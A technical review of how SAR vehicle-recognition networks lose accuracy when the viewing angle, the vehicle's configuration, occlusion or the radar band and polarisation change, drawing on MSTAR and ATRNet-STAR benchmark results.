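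*New SAR Target Recognition Based on YOLO and Very Deep Multi-Canonical Correlation* (Amrani, Bey and Amamra, 2021) compares methods on the four classes at 30°. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 81%, and the paper's own 19-layer network scored 98.87%. A good network therefore loses very little accuracy on this test when the angle changes by 13°.

*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still uses both tests. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from three or four vehicles that look quite different from one another and ATRNet-STAR offers a much harder test.

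### Depression angle on ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on the 15° images of ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the other three angles. ConvNeXt scored highest at each new angle.

| Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four angles (SOC-40) | All four angles | 96.0% |
| 15° only | 30° | 63.2% |
| 15° only | 45° | 45.1% |
| 15° only | 60° | 21.3% |

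At 60° the network is still right about eight times as often as chance, but it mislabels almost four chips in five. It lost 33 points of accuracy when the angle changed by 15°, whereas good networks lose only a few points on MSTAR when it changes by 13°. The larger number of classes probably accounts for much of the difference, since many of the 40 types are similar cars, vans and trucks. The scenes also matter because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a new angle changes the clutter and which parts of a vehicle are hidden behind other objects.

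Part of the fall could come from the training set, which is a third the size of SOC-40's, but two of Shaya's results suggest that this part is modest. With 28,800 training images from all four angles, ConvNeXt still scored 90.8% on SOC-40. With only 8,280 images from a single depression angle, it scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from the same angle. Near-copies of training images inflate both figures, but a smaller training set still cannot plausibly explain most of the fall to 21%.

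### Azimuth

A small change in azimuth can remove scattering centres. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) compares simulated and measured images of SLICY, the artificial test object in the MSTAR release. At a depression angle of 45°, three scattering centres disappear between azimuths of about 1° and 4°, leaving mainly the echoes from the ends of edges. SLICY consists of simple shapes, so it is probably a more extreme case than a real vehicle.

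Changes in azimuth cause little trouble in the usual MSTAR test, because the training set has an image chip for nearly every direction. In the azimuth setting of ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues trained networks on azimuths from 0° to 60°, at all four depression angles, and tested them on the remaining azimuths. ConvNeXt scored 21.1%, and the best network scored only 29.0%.

| Azimuth of the test images | ConvNeXt accuracy |
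|---|---|
| 60° to 120° | 26.2% |
| 120° to 180° | 13.5% |
| 180° to 240° | 19.9% |
| 240° to 300° | 10.6% |
| 300° to 360° | 36.6% |

The two sectors next to the training sector score highest, as expected. The opposite sector, from 180° to 240°, scores higher than the sectors on either side of it. Vehicle symmetry may be the reason. If azimuth is measured from the vehicle's nose, views between 300° and 360° roughly mirror the training views, because most vehicles have similar left and right sides. From the opposite direction, the outline has the same slant in the image, but the front and back are swapped. This explanation is a guess, and no experiment here isolates the effect of symmetry.

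The azimuth setting also has a small training set with few distinct views, because outside the urban scene a 60° sector holds only two or three directions. The 21.1% figure therefore applies to a library that covers a narrow, thinly sampled range of azimuths. The setting does not measure a more common case, a library with gaps of 10° or 20° between directions.

### The same number of images at every angle

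Shaya designed an experiment to separate the effect of angle from the effect of training-set size. Every network trained on 230 chips per class, whichever depression angles they came from, because the smallest group, one class at 15°, had only 236 chips. For each of the 14 ways to choose one, two or three of the four depression angles, Shaya trained three ConvNeXt networks and tested them on every angle left out of training. The test chips come from the official SOC-40 test set. Because they were taken at a different depression angle from any training chip, near-copies cannot inflate these scores.

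The table lists the networks trained at a single angle. The figures in brackets are accuracies on held-out images from the training angle, where near-copies of training images inflate the score.

| Training angle | Test at 15° | Test at 30° | Test at 45° | Test at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
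| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Shaya reports a mean accuracy over all 14 choices of 57% when the nearest training angle is 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya describes this as a loss of 15 to 20 points for each 15° step, but the means fall by 18 points and then 13. The first 15° away from the training angle reduces accuracy more than either later step, by about 30 points when measured against the inflated baseline.

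Accuracy depends on the test angle as well as on the gap between training and test angles. At a gap of 15°, individual results range from 37% to 73%, so an estimate based only on the gap could be off by 20 points. Much of that range comes from the test angle. Networks with a training angle 15° away averaged 65% on 30° images and 63% on 45° images, but only 39% on 60° images. A network trained at 45° did better on 15° images than on 60° images, even though the 60° images were closer to its training angle.

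### Why extra training angles did not help

At a gap of 15°, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Accuracy fell because the total number of training images was fixed, so each added angle left fewer images at the angle nearest the test angle. With three training angles, the network had only about 77 images per class at each angle.

A network trained only on images taken at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°. Replacing half of those images with 15° images lowered accuracy to 63.9%, because the 15° images were further from the test angle and did little to make up for the lost 30° images. Replacing half with 60° images instead, so that the training angles lay on both sides of the test angle, gave an accuracy of 71.3%.

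Adding 60° images fully made up for the loss of half the 30° images, even though a network trained only at 60° scored just 49.8% on the 45° images. Keeping all the 30° images and adding 60° ones might therefore improve accuracy. Shaya did not test this, and says that more angles might help if there were much more data at each one.

For the official ATRNet-STAR results, Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on more than twice as many 15° images as Shaya did, which gives a rough idea of the effect of adding training data from a single angle.

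| Test angle | Shaya, 8,280 training images | Liu and colleagues, 22,520 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| 45° | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 60° | 22.4% | 21.3% |

Training on the larger set raised accuracy by almost nine points at the nearest angle and four at the next, but did not raise it at 60°. The training methods also differed, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but extra images from one angle seem to help only at nearby angles.

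### Why the direction of the change matters

Classifiers lose less accuracy when they are trained at a steep angle and tested at a shallow one than when the angles are reversed. This holds for all six pairs of angles in Shaya's table. The difference is under one point for 30° and 45°, but it is larger for 45° and 60°, where a network trained at 60° scored 49.8% on 45° images and one trained at 45° scored 41.6% on 60° images.

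Shaya offers a physical explanation, but says it is untested: shadow length, layover and the dominant scattering centres all change with depression angle, and they change fastest at the steep end. The geometry supports this for layover, which grows more than twice as much between 45° and 60° as between 15° and 30°, but most of the shadow's shortening happens at the shallow end.

The physical difference between a 45° image and a 60° image is the same whichever one the network trained on. A large difference can explain why accuracy is low for pairs that include 60°, but not why accuracy also depends on which angle was used for training.

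One simpler cause may be that 60° images are harder to classify. A network trained and tested at 60° scored only 82.8% on held-out images, while networks trained and tested at the other angles scored 88% to 89%. That gap of five or six points would account for most of the seven-to-nine-point asymmetry in pairs that include 60°. It would not explain the four-to-six-point asymmetry in pairs that include 15° but not 60°, because accuracy at the training angles is nearly equal in those pairs.

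Shadows might explain those pairs. A network trained at 15° can learn to use the outline of a long shadow, which mostly disappears at steeper angles, while one trained at 45° sees only a short shadow and must rely more on the vehicle's echoes. Shaya's experiments do not settle this. Repeating the comparison with shadows blanked out in both training and test images would show whether the asymmetry shrinks.

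### When the library has most vehicles at an angle but not all

In the experiments described so far, either every class had training images at the test angle or none did. Real reference libraries are more uneven. An air force might have images of most vehicles at 60° but only images from shallower angles for a few. Shaya simulated this case.

Shaya trained each network at two depression angles, A and B, and tested it at B. Thirty of the 40 classes had 115 training chips at each angle. The other ten had 230 at A and none at B. Shaya ran four versions of the experiment, so that each class was missing from the training images at B once, and trained three networks for each version. The natural comparison is with the earlier experiment in which no class had training images at B, because the missing classes had the same training images in both and only the other classes' images differed.

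| Training angle A → test angle B | Accuracy when no class has images at B | Accuracy on the ten missing classes | Accuracy on the other 30 classes | Missing-class chips labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Adding 60° images of 30 vehicles made the network worse at recognising the ten vehicles without them. At a viewing-angle gap of 45°, accuracy on the vehicles without added images fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and to 2.7% for one group of ten. At a gap of 15°, it fell by about two percentage points.

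Shaya compares the 89.5% with the 75% of chips that a uniform guess would assign to the 30 library classes. The effect is clearer among the errors alone. On the 60° test, the network mislabelled 91% of the missing-class chips, so about 98% of those errors named one of the 30 vehicles in the library at that angle. If the errors had been spread evenly over the 39 wrong classes, that share would have been 77%.

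Shaya suggests that the network learns to treat the look of angle B as a sign that the vehicle is one of the 30. Bayes' rule shows why training would encourage this. For a chip with vehicle echoes v at angle b, the probability of class y is

P(y | v, b) ∝ P(v | y, b) · P(b | y) · P(y)

All classes have the same number of training chips, so P(y) is equal. P(B | y) is one half for the 30 library classes, because half their chips come from angle B, and zero for the ten missing classes. A network that fitted these training statistics perfectly would never predict a missing class at angle B. Real networks sometimes do, presumably because they cannot separate the angle's effect on the image from the vehicle's. That separation becomes easier as the two angles differ more, which is consistent with the effect growing with the gap.

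The overall score hides the problem by making the added images look like a complete success. If all 40 vehicle types were equally common at 60°, the network with the partial library would score about 54%, compared with 22% for a network with no 60° images.

Research on ordinary images has found that training on more combinations of object and viewpoint helps networks recognize combinations missing from the training data. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained networks on rendered cars, photographs of toy vehicles and handwritten digits. They withheld some combinations, such as one car model seen from the side, and varied how many of the others appeared in training while keeping the total number of training images the same. Networks that saw more combinations did somewhat worse on the ones they had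 seen but much better on the withheld ones.

The studies' designs probably explain their different results. Madan and colleagues' training sets included every object from the same number of viewpoints, so adding combinations of object and viewpoint showed each object from more directions. In Shaya's partial library, the extra coverage went only to the 30 classes that already had images at the test angle. The ten classes without such images still appeared at a single angle, which set them apart from the rest. The two studies suggest that gaps in coverage reduce accuracy less when they are spread evenly across the library than when they are concentrated in the same few vehicles.

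### Deferring to an analyst

A radar operator normally knows the depression angle of each image, because it follows from the position of the aircraft. Shaya proposes, but does not test, a rule that uses this angle. For each candidate class, the software computes the difference between the image's angle and the nearest angle at which the library holds that class, and it passes the chip to a human analyst if the difference is large. The rule uses data the system already has and doesn't require a better network.

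The check's usefulness depends on which classes the software treats as candidates. If it checked only the class that the network named, it would accept most of the wrong labels on missing-class chips. On the 60° test, the network gave 89.5% of these chips the name of a vehicle that the library held at 60°, so their gap would be zero and the software would accept them. It would send the analyst only the other 10.5%, most of which the network had labelled correctly, since its accuracy on the missing classes was 9.0%.

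If the software treats all 40 classes as candidates, it avoids this mistake but defers every chip at 60°, because ten classes always have a 45° gap. The deferred chips would include those from the 30 library classes, which the network labels correctly 68.6% of the time, so this would use a lot of scarce analyst time. A workable version needs outside information to shorten the list of candidates, such as which vehicles operate in the area. The network's own ranking cannot safely be used to shorten the list, because a network that has learned to rule out the missing classes at that angle will rank them low.

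The threshold is also an open question, because ATRNet-STAR has depression angles only in steps of 15° and Shaya could not measure losses at smaller gaps. At a 15° gap, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%, while on MSTAR a 13° gap barely reduced accuracy for three or four distinct vehicles. A threshold would therefore have to depend on the angles and vehicles involved. Shaya used one network design and one set of image counts, and tested the partial library on only three pairs of angles.

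Azimuth is harder to handle in this way because software has to estimate from the image which way the vehicle is facing. Liu and colleagues warn that such estimates can be wrong. An estimate that confused front and back would be off by 180°, and the software might then wrongly conclude that the library has a close match for the view.

The network's confidence scores might also expose some of these errors. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications but reports no confidence scores, and the networks had no option to decline. A test could measure how many missing-class chips fall below a confidence threshold and how many correct answers the same threshold would discard. The results would show whether the angle rule adds anything to this simpler check.

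## What happens when the vehicle has another configuration, is partly hidden or is camouflaged?

A classifier learns the label "T-72" from a few particular tanks. Other T-72s may carry different equipment, have their turrets turned another way or stand partly behind a tree, and each difference changes the radar echoes even at a familiar viewing angle. The most common public tests often include unfamiliar vehicles of a known type, but they cover parts in different positions and real obstructions much less, and they don't cover camouflage.

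### Unfamiliar vehicles of a familiar type

Researchers who use MSTAR distinguish between versions of a vehicle type, which come from different production designs, and configurations, which share a design but carry different equipment, such as side skirts or external fuel drums. The public images include three BMP-2s and eleven T-72s, each with its own serial number, so a researcher can train a classifier on one T-72 and test it on the others.

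Differences between vehicles of the same type matter even when every vehicle is in the training set. In the survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, accuracy on the ten-class standard test averages 99.1% when the BMP-2 and T-72 classes contain one vehicle each, and 96.5% when they contain three each. Errors are almost four times as frequent with the four extra vehicles. The two averages come from different papers, so part of the gap may be due to the methods used. Neural networks are about 4 points more accurate than sparse representation on the three-vehicle test, but only 0.7 points more accurate on the one-vehicle test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf think that sparse methods lose the fine details that vary within a type because they shrink the image first.

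Training on one vehicle and testing on another of the same type is harder still. Worrell, Parker and Bryant describe early experiments in which some types varied so much from one vehicle to the next that recognition became difficult. Mixture templates, which combine images of several variants, improved the results.

Neural networks have since scored much higher. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR*, first published in 2020, describes a network that classifies a chip and outlines the vehicle in it at the same time. The two tasks share the network's first layers, and training minimises the sum of their errors. The training set contained one BMP-2, one BTR-70, one BRDM-2 and one T-72, all at a 17° depression angle. The configuration test used two other BMP-2s and five other T-72s at 15° and 17°.

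| Test vehicle | Chips | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BMP-2 9566 | 428 | 93.9% |
| BMP-2 c21 | 429 | 96.0% |
| T-72 812 | 426 | 99.1% |
| T-72 A04 | 573 | 99.7% |
| T-72 A05 | 573 | 100% |
| T-72 A07 | 573 | 99.8% |
| T-72 A10 | 567 | 100% |

The paper gives an accuracy of 96.93% for the first vehicle, but the percentages in that row then add up to 103%. With 93.93% they add up to 100%, and the average of the seven rates matches the published overall accuracy of 98.36%. Counting every chip equally gives an accuracy of 98.6%, with 50 errors in 3,569 chips. Of those errors, 43 are on BMP-2s, and the network labelled 31 of these "T-72".

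In a separate version test, the same network averaged 99.21% accuracy on chips of five more T-72s, slightly above its 99.13% on the standard ten-class test. This comparison alone shows no loss of accuracy on unfamiliar tanks.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the test chips show T-72s. A classifier that always answered "T-72" would score 100% on the version test, which contains nothing else, and 76% on the configuration test, where 2,712 chips show T-72s. Neither test measures how often the network mistakes vehicles other than the two BMP-2s for a T-72. The T-72 is also the only tank among the four types, so the network never had to tell it from another tank, such as the T-62.

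One programme also imaged all the vehicles with the same radar, on open grass and at the same two depression angles. Liu and colleagues note that MSTAR covered three grasslands but that most of the public images come from one location. An unfamiliar T-72 in the field would usually also be in a new place and seen from a new angle. The paper reporting 100% for A05 identifies the test vehicles only by serial number, so a reader cannot tell whether that result reflects a large change in equipment or almost none.

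The version test that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list as the most common is more demanding because it includes both a T-62 and a T-72. However, it mixes unfamiliar BMP-2s and T-72s with the same BTR-60 and T-62 used in training, and those two familiar vehicles account for 468 of the 1,246 test chips. A classifier that got 99% of the familiar vehicles' chips right but only 70% of the others would still score 81% overall.

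ATRNet-STAR offers no alternative. None of its seven official settings substitutes another vehicle of the same type or alters a vehicle's equipment.

### The tank that one network kept getting wrong

Dong and colleagues ran the version test on the same five T-72s with VGG16, a standard image network. They then repeated it with their background correction, which adds a second network that learns to give less weight to features of the ground.

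| T-72 | Chips | VGG16 | VGG16 with background correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A32 | 572 | 88.5% | 96.0% |
| A62 | 573 | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| A63 | 573 | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| A64 | 573 | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| S7 | 419 | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| All five | 2,710 | 90.9% | 94.0% |

The correction cut the errors from 161 to 79 on the four tanks whose numbers begin with A, but only from 85 to 83 on S7. The ground may have caused many of the errors on the first four, while S7 may differ from the training tank mainly in the vehicle itself, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

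The multi-task network, which also trained on T-72 number 132, labelled 98.3% of the S7 chips correctly. Its training used hand-drawn outlines and ten randomly placed crops of each image, neither of which VGG16 had. VGG16 was also a weak network to begin with, scoring only 92.8% on the standard ten-class test. A classifier's accuracy loss on an unfamiliar tank therefore depends heavily on its training.

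Five tanks are also a small sample. The 2,710 chips are not independent tests, because chips of one tank resemble one another, and VGG16's accuracy ranged from 80% to 96% between tanks. If each tank counts as one observation, the 95% margin on VGG16's 90.9% accuracy is about eight percentage points either way, compared with about one point if the chips were independent. Even the wider margin depends on the generous assumption that these five tanks are a random sample of T-72s.

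### When the vehicle and the angle both change

In the field, an unfamiliar vehicle often appears at an unfamiliar angle. Mossing and Ross tested a baseline template matcher within the MSTAR programme, first with one condition changed at a time and then with some changed together. They described the work in their 1998 paper, *An Evaluation of SAR ATR Algorithm Performance Sensitivity to MSTAR Extended Operating Conditions*. Comparing the two sets of tests can show whether the loss from combined changes equals the sum of the separate losses.

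The public results of the multi-task network allow a rough comparison of the same kind. The network trained on T-72 number 132. In a test at depression angles of 15° and 17°, it labelled every chip of T-72 number A64 correctly. In a test at 30°, it labelled 88.2% of the T-72 chips correctly. These were apparently also of A64, because Dong and colleagues list the same number of chips, 288, under that serial number. The other three types in the 30° test were the same vehicles as in training, and the network correctly labelled 99.3% of the 2S1 chips, 95.1% of the BRDM-2 chips and 93.1% of the ZSU-23-4 chips.

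The unfamiliar tank alone did not reduce accuracy, the new angle alone reduced it by one to seven points, and the two together reduced it by twelve. This suggests that the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, but the evidence comes from one tank. The classifier labelled every misclassified T-72 chip at 30° as "2S1", a class that was not available in the version test, so some of the loss may come from the different list of classes.

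The two networks also differ in whether a new angle or an unfamiliar T-72 reduces accuracy more. VGG16 scored 96.4% on familiar vehicles at 30° and 90.9% on unfamiliar T-72s at familiar angles. The multi-task network scored 94.0% at 30° and 99.2% on the unfamiliar T-72s. Its 30° test was harder than VGG16's because it changed the T-72 as well as the angle, but the T-72 change affects only a quarter of the chips and cannot explain the whole reversal.

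### Moved parts

Turning a tank's turret moves the turret's radar echoes but leaves many of the hull's in place. Engineers call this kind of change articulation. If the hull and turret can each point in 360 directions, one tank has 129,600 possible views at a single depression angle, far more than anyone could measure. Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, tested whether a library of tanks with their turrets forward is enough to recognize tanks with their turrets turned.

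Their software finds the 38 strongest scattering centres in a chip, rather than comparing whole images, and records the distance and direction between the two centres in each of the 703 possible pairs (38 × 37 / 2). It then looks up each pair in a table built from library images at each degree of azimuth. A pair adds a vote for every library view that contains a similar pair, with positions within one pixel and brightness within 9%. The software chooses the view with the most votes. Turning the turret disrupts the pairs that include it, but the pairs on the hull can still add votes for the right vehicle.

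The test on measured data used T-72 number A64 and a ZSU-23-4, both at a 30° depression angle with the turret turned 45° from straight ahead. The library held the same two vehicles at the same depression angle with their turrets forward. The software identified the vehicle correctly in all 98 chips of the T-72 and all 94 of the ZSU-23-4.

With only two vehicles to choose from, a random guess is right half the time, and these two look quite different. The test also changed only the turret. It shows that echoes from the hull can be enough for a match, but it doesn't show that software could pick out a T-72 with a turned turret from a group of similar tanks.

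Jones and Bhanu also measured how many scattering centres stay in place when the turret turns. Their measure is

L = max over t of 100 · m(t)/n

where n is the number of centres compared, t is a shift of one image relative to the other, and m(t) is the number of centres that coincide after the shift. With n = 40, an average of 16.5% of the centres coincided exactly and 56.5% coincided to within one pixel.

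Some of these matches are coincidences. A T-72 fills roughly 600 to 1,000 pixels of an MSTAR image, and 40 centres and their neighbouring pixels can cover up to 360 of them. A randomly placed centre would therefore often fall within one pixel of another, but it would coincide exactly only about 4% to 7% of the time. The 16.5% of centres that match exactly are thus the better evidence that part of the pattern survives.

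Jones and Bhanu ran a larger test on simulated images, which included three tanks and a Scud missile launcher, using a simpler version of the software that ignores brightness. The library images showed the turrets facing forward and the missile lowered, while the test images showed the turrets turned by 60° or 90° and the missile raised. Of the centres, 48% coincided exactly, almost three times the share in the measured images.

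| Vehicle (simulated) | Centres that stayed in place | Chips labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Scud launcher | 54% | 360 of 360 |
| T-80 | 54% | 720 of 720 |
| T-72 | 49% | 662 of 720 |
| M1A1 | 38% | 605 of 720 |

The M1A1 has a much larger turret than the other tanks, so more of its echoes move when the turret turns. The software labelled 112 of the 115 misidentified M1A1 chips "T-80". The measured test included only one tank, so it could not reveal confusion between similar tanks.

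The software did show a different weakness on the measured data, misidentifying a vehicle that was not in its library. Jones and Bhanu gave it 254 chips of that vehicle, a BRDM-2. When it had to choose a vehicle from the library, it called every chip a T-72. Jones and Bhanu then required at least 2,100 votes for an identification. All 98 T-72 chips and 92 of the 94 ZSU-23-4 chips met this threshold, but so did 32 of the BRDM-2 chips (12.6%).

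These results come from matching individual scattering centres, so they do not show how a modern neural network would handle a turned turret. Jones and Bhanu expected the neural networks of their day to do badly because those networks relied on features of the whole target, such as its outline, that change when a part moves, but they did not test this. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the five most used kinds of EOC test, and none of them covers articulation. Those tests change the depression angle, the vehicle's version, the noise, the resolution or the visible part of the target.

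The model-based approach that Keydel and colleagues favoured does not need a huge library, because software can turn the turret of a 3D model and predict the new image. The prediction is only as good as the model, and the gap between 48% and 16.5% suggests that simulated echoes can be too orderly.

### Hiding part of the target

In the usual occlusion test, researchers train a classifier on complete MSTAR chips of ten classes and test it on chips taken at a 15° depression angle, with 10% to 50% of the target hidden in steps of 10%. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers generally hide part of the target by setting a region of the image to zero. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf plot the published results and conclude that most types of method reach an "attractive" accuracy. They count methods based on scattering centres, sparse representation and neural networks among the most robust.

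The voting scheme of Jones and Bhanu shows why a method built on local features can still work when much of a vehicle is hidden. If half of the 38 centres disappear, the remaining 19 form 171 pairs, about a quarter of the original 703. The scheme still picks the right vehicle as long as the wrong ones collect fewer votes. Comparing whole outlines lacks this tolerance, because hiding one end of a vehicle changes its length and shape. Jones and Bhanu note that some earlier methods had reported results only for small amounts of occlusion, typically 25% or less. One of these recognised the front, middle and rear of a vehicle separately and then combined the answers.

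Occlusion makes unknown vehicles harder to reject. A half-hidden T-72 would collect roughly a quarter of its usual votes and could easily fall below the threshold that rejected most of the BRDM-2 chips. Lowering the threshold would keep the T-72 but also admit more BRDM-2s. The usual occlusion test cannot reveal this problem, because all its chips belong to known classes and the classifier has to assign each chip to one of those classes.

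The percentage of a vehicle that is hidden is also a poor measure of how much information is lost. A few bright corners produce much of the vehicle's radar echo, so hiding a tenth of it could lose more information than hiding a third, depending on which parts are hidden.

Liu and colleagues object that replacing part of an image with zero values does not resemble real occlusion. They compared images of one sport utility vehicle on bare soil, at a factory and in woodland, taken from matching angles. Shadows weakened the vehicle's echoes at the factory, while layover added echoes from the trees in woodland. The vehicle's own shadow was also less distinct in these scenes than in MSTAR images. Blanking a region does not reproduce the added echoes, and it leaves the rest of the vehicle and its shadow unchanged.

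Accuracy on chips blanked to simulate hiding could be higher or lower than accuracy on vehicles that are really hidden to the same degree. The simulated tests may be too easy because they add no misleading echoes. They may also be too hard for some networks because a patch of perfect black is unlike anything in the training images, a problem that also complicated the masking experiments of Belloni and colleagues.

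Liu and colleagues used real scenes rather than simulated occlusion in their benchmark. This makes the occlusion realistic, but it also makes its effect impossible to isolate. Most classifiers trained on open ground failed in woodland in the scene test, and the cause may be hidden parts, added echoes or the new ground itself. The annotations record the vehicle's size and position, the scene and the sensor settings, but the paper lists no measure of how much of the vehicle is hidden. With such a measure, researchers could compare lightly and heavily hidden vehicles within one scene.

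The real images also leave out some of the hardest cases. In woodland, the drone covered 11 vehicle types from 12 azimuths and 4 depression angles, in 2 bands and 4 polarisations, which should give 8,448 images counting both ground-range and slant-range versions. The bare-soil scene has the same design and contains all 8,448, but the woodland scene contains 8,094. Liu and colleagues explain that some targets were too heavily hidden to label, which probably accounts for most of the 354 missing images. These are only about 4% of the total, but a classifier would probably do worst on them, and accuracy figures for woodland exclude them.

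### Camouflage and decoys

Neither ATRNet-STAR's seven settings nor the five most used kinds of EOC test on MSTAR include camouflaged vehicles, so these benchmarks provide no accuracy figures for a vehicle under a net, covered in foliage or painted in a camouflage pattern. Zhou and colleagues list articulation, layover and occlusion among the conditions that a recognition system must withstand, but there is little test data for articulation or layover.

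The occlusion results cannot show how camouflage affects accuracy, because they are based on the assumption that part of the vehicle returns no echo while the rest stays the same. A camouflage covering can affect the whole vehicle and produces echoes of its own. A result from one kind of sensor would also not apply to another, because the same covering could have a large effect on a radar image and a small effect on a camera image, or the reverse.

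A direct measurement would need images of the same vehicles with and without the covering, taken from the same angles, in the same place and with the same sensor. It would also need to measure detection, because if the covering stops the detector from finding a vehicle, no chip of it reaches the classifier. A test on chips alone would leave out these missed vehicles, just as the woodland images leave out the vehicles that nobody could label.

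Decoys need a different measure because a classifier should reject them as non-targets, and the usual forced-choice test contains only targets. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out that MSTAR includes a decoy, SLICY, but that the vast majority of papers leave it out.

Adding SLICY would not help much, since it is a set of simple shapes that does not imitate a vehicle. Jones and Bhanu's BRDM-2 experiment is closer to a decoy test, although the BRDM-2 is a real scout car. Their software classified all 254 BRDM-2 chips as a T-72 when it had to choose, and still accepted 32 when it could decline. A decoy built to look like a T-72 would presumably be accepted more often than the BRDM-2, which does not resemble one.

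## What happens when the radar changes?

Measured images are expensive to collect, so an air force that buys a new radar will want to keep using the reference library it recorded with the old one. The new radar may differ in frequency band, polarisation, resolution or image processing. Zhou and colleagues say an effective recognition system must handle different bands and resolutions. In published tests, good classifiers lose a modest amount of accuracy when only the band or polarisation changes, but detectors do very badly when both the radar and the location change.

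### How the radar shapes the image

A radar's frequency band sets its wavelength, which is 3.1 centimetres for ATRNet-STAR's X-band images (9.6 gigahertz) and 2.1 centimetres for its Ku-band images (14.6 gigahertz). The echoes come from the same corners and edges in both bands, so the scattering centres stay roughly in place. By contrast, switching from a visible-light to an infrared camera replaces reflected light with heat. The brightness of the scattering centres still changes between radar bands. The echo from a two-metre edge drops to zero 0.45° from its peak in X band and 0.29° in Ku band, so an edge that shows in one band may not show in the other.

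Reflectors too close together for the radar to separate also interfere with each other. If one lies a distance d further from the radar than the other, and their echo strengths are A₁ and A₂, the power of the combined echo is

P = A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂ cos(4πfd/c)

where f is the frequency and c the speed of light. Take two equal reflectors with d = 4 centimetres, each of which would return a power of 1 alone. Together they return about 0.15 at 9.6 gigahertz and 3.6 at 14.6 gigahertz. A bright point in one band can therefore nearly vanish in the other.

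Polarisation is the orientation of the wave's electric field. HH means the radar sends and receives horizontal waves, VV means it sends and receives vertical ones, and HV or VH means it sends one and receives the other. A right-angle metal corner with a level crease is bright in HH and VV but almost invisible in HV. If the crease tilts by 45°, the corner turns horizontal waves into vertical ones and shows up in HV instead. Liu and colleagues measured the share of bright pixels around each vehicle in ATRNet-STAR's sandstone scene and found that it varied noticeably with both band and polarisation.

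Resolution determines how many separate points a vehicle produces. In the distance direction, the smallest separation a radar can resolve is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in its pulse. ATRNet-STAR's 1.2 gigahertz gives 0.125 metres. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 360 resolution cells at 0.15 metres, 90 at MSTAR's 0.3 metres, eight at 1 metre and only one at 3 metres. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (Qin, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes fine images as rich in texture and separate bright points, and coarse ones as blurred outlines or a few main points. A network trained on fine images learns to rely on details that coarse images lack.

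Image processing adds further differences. For their ground-range chips, Liu and colleagues mapped the wide range of echo strengths to 256 grey levels on a nonlinear scale, and another radar's software may use a different one. *Reciprocal Translation between SAR and Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2019) notes that images from different radars are not calibrated against each other, so the same echo can have a different brightness in each. Before training, Shaya stretched the contrast of every chip to a common range. This removes overall brightness differences but not changes in which points are bright.

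### Band and polarisation on ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues trained networks on X-band images and tested them on Ku-band images, and vice versa. In a separate test, they trained on HH images and tested on the other three polarisations. The table shows the accuracy of six of their ten networks.

| Network | Matched (SOC-40) | X to Ku | Ku to X | HH to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
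| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| ResNet34 | 91.7% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 70.5% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 63.1% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 55.1% |
| MS-CVNets | 80.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 49.0% |

ConvNeXt lost 8 to 13 points and made three to four times as many errors. It did worse when trained in Ku band, but SARATR-X and HDANet did equally well whichever band they trained in, so neither band is clearly better for training.

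Some of the loss comes from smaller training sets, since these tests use less than half as many training images as SOC-40. Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 90.8% on SOC-40 when trained on a similarly reduced number. Compared with that figure, accuracy falls by two or three percentage points when the radar changes from X to Ku band, about six when it changes from Ku to X, and about eight when the polarisation changes. These are rough estimates, because Shaya's training method differed from that of Liu and colleagues.

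Losses are larger when the software also has to find the vehicle. Liu and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 88.3% under matched conditions, 72.9% from X band to Ku band and 58.3% on the new polarisations.

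### Networks that use phase

Phase is the point a radar wave has reached in its cycle when the echo returns. Most classifiers discard it and keep only the magnitude, or strength, of each pixel. MS-CVNets and LDSF use the complex image, which contains both. This seemed to help them in new scenes, but they lost more accuracy than the eight magnitude-only networks when the radar settings changed. On a new band, they lost 17 to 27 points of accuracy, compared with 7 to 16 for the magnitude-only networks. On new polarisations, they lost 32 or 33 points, compared with 12 to 26.

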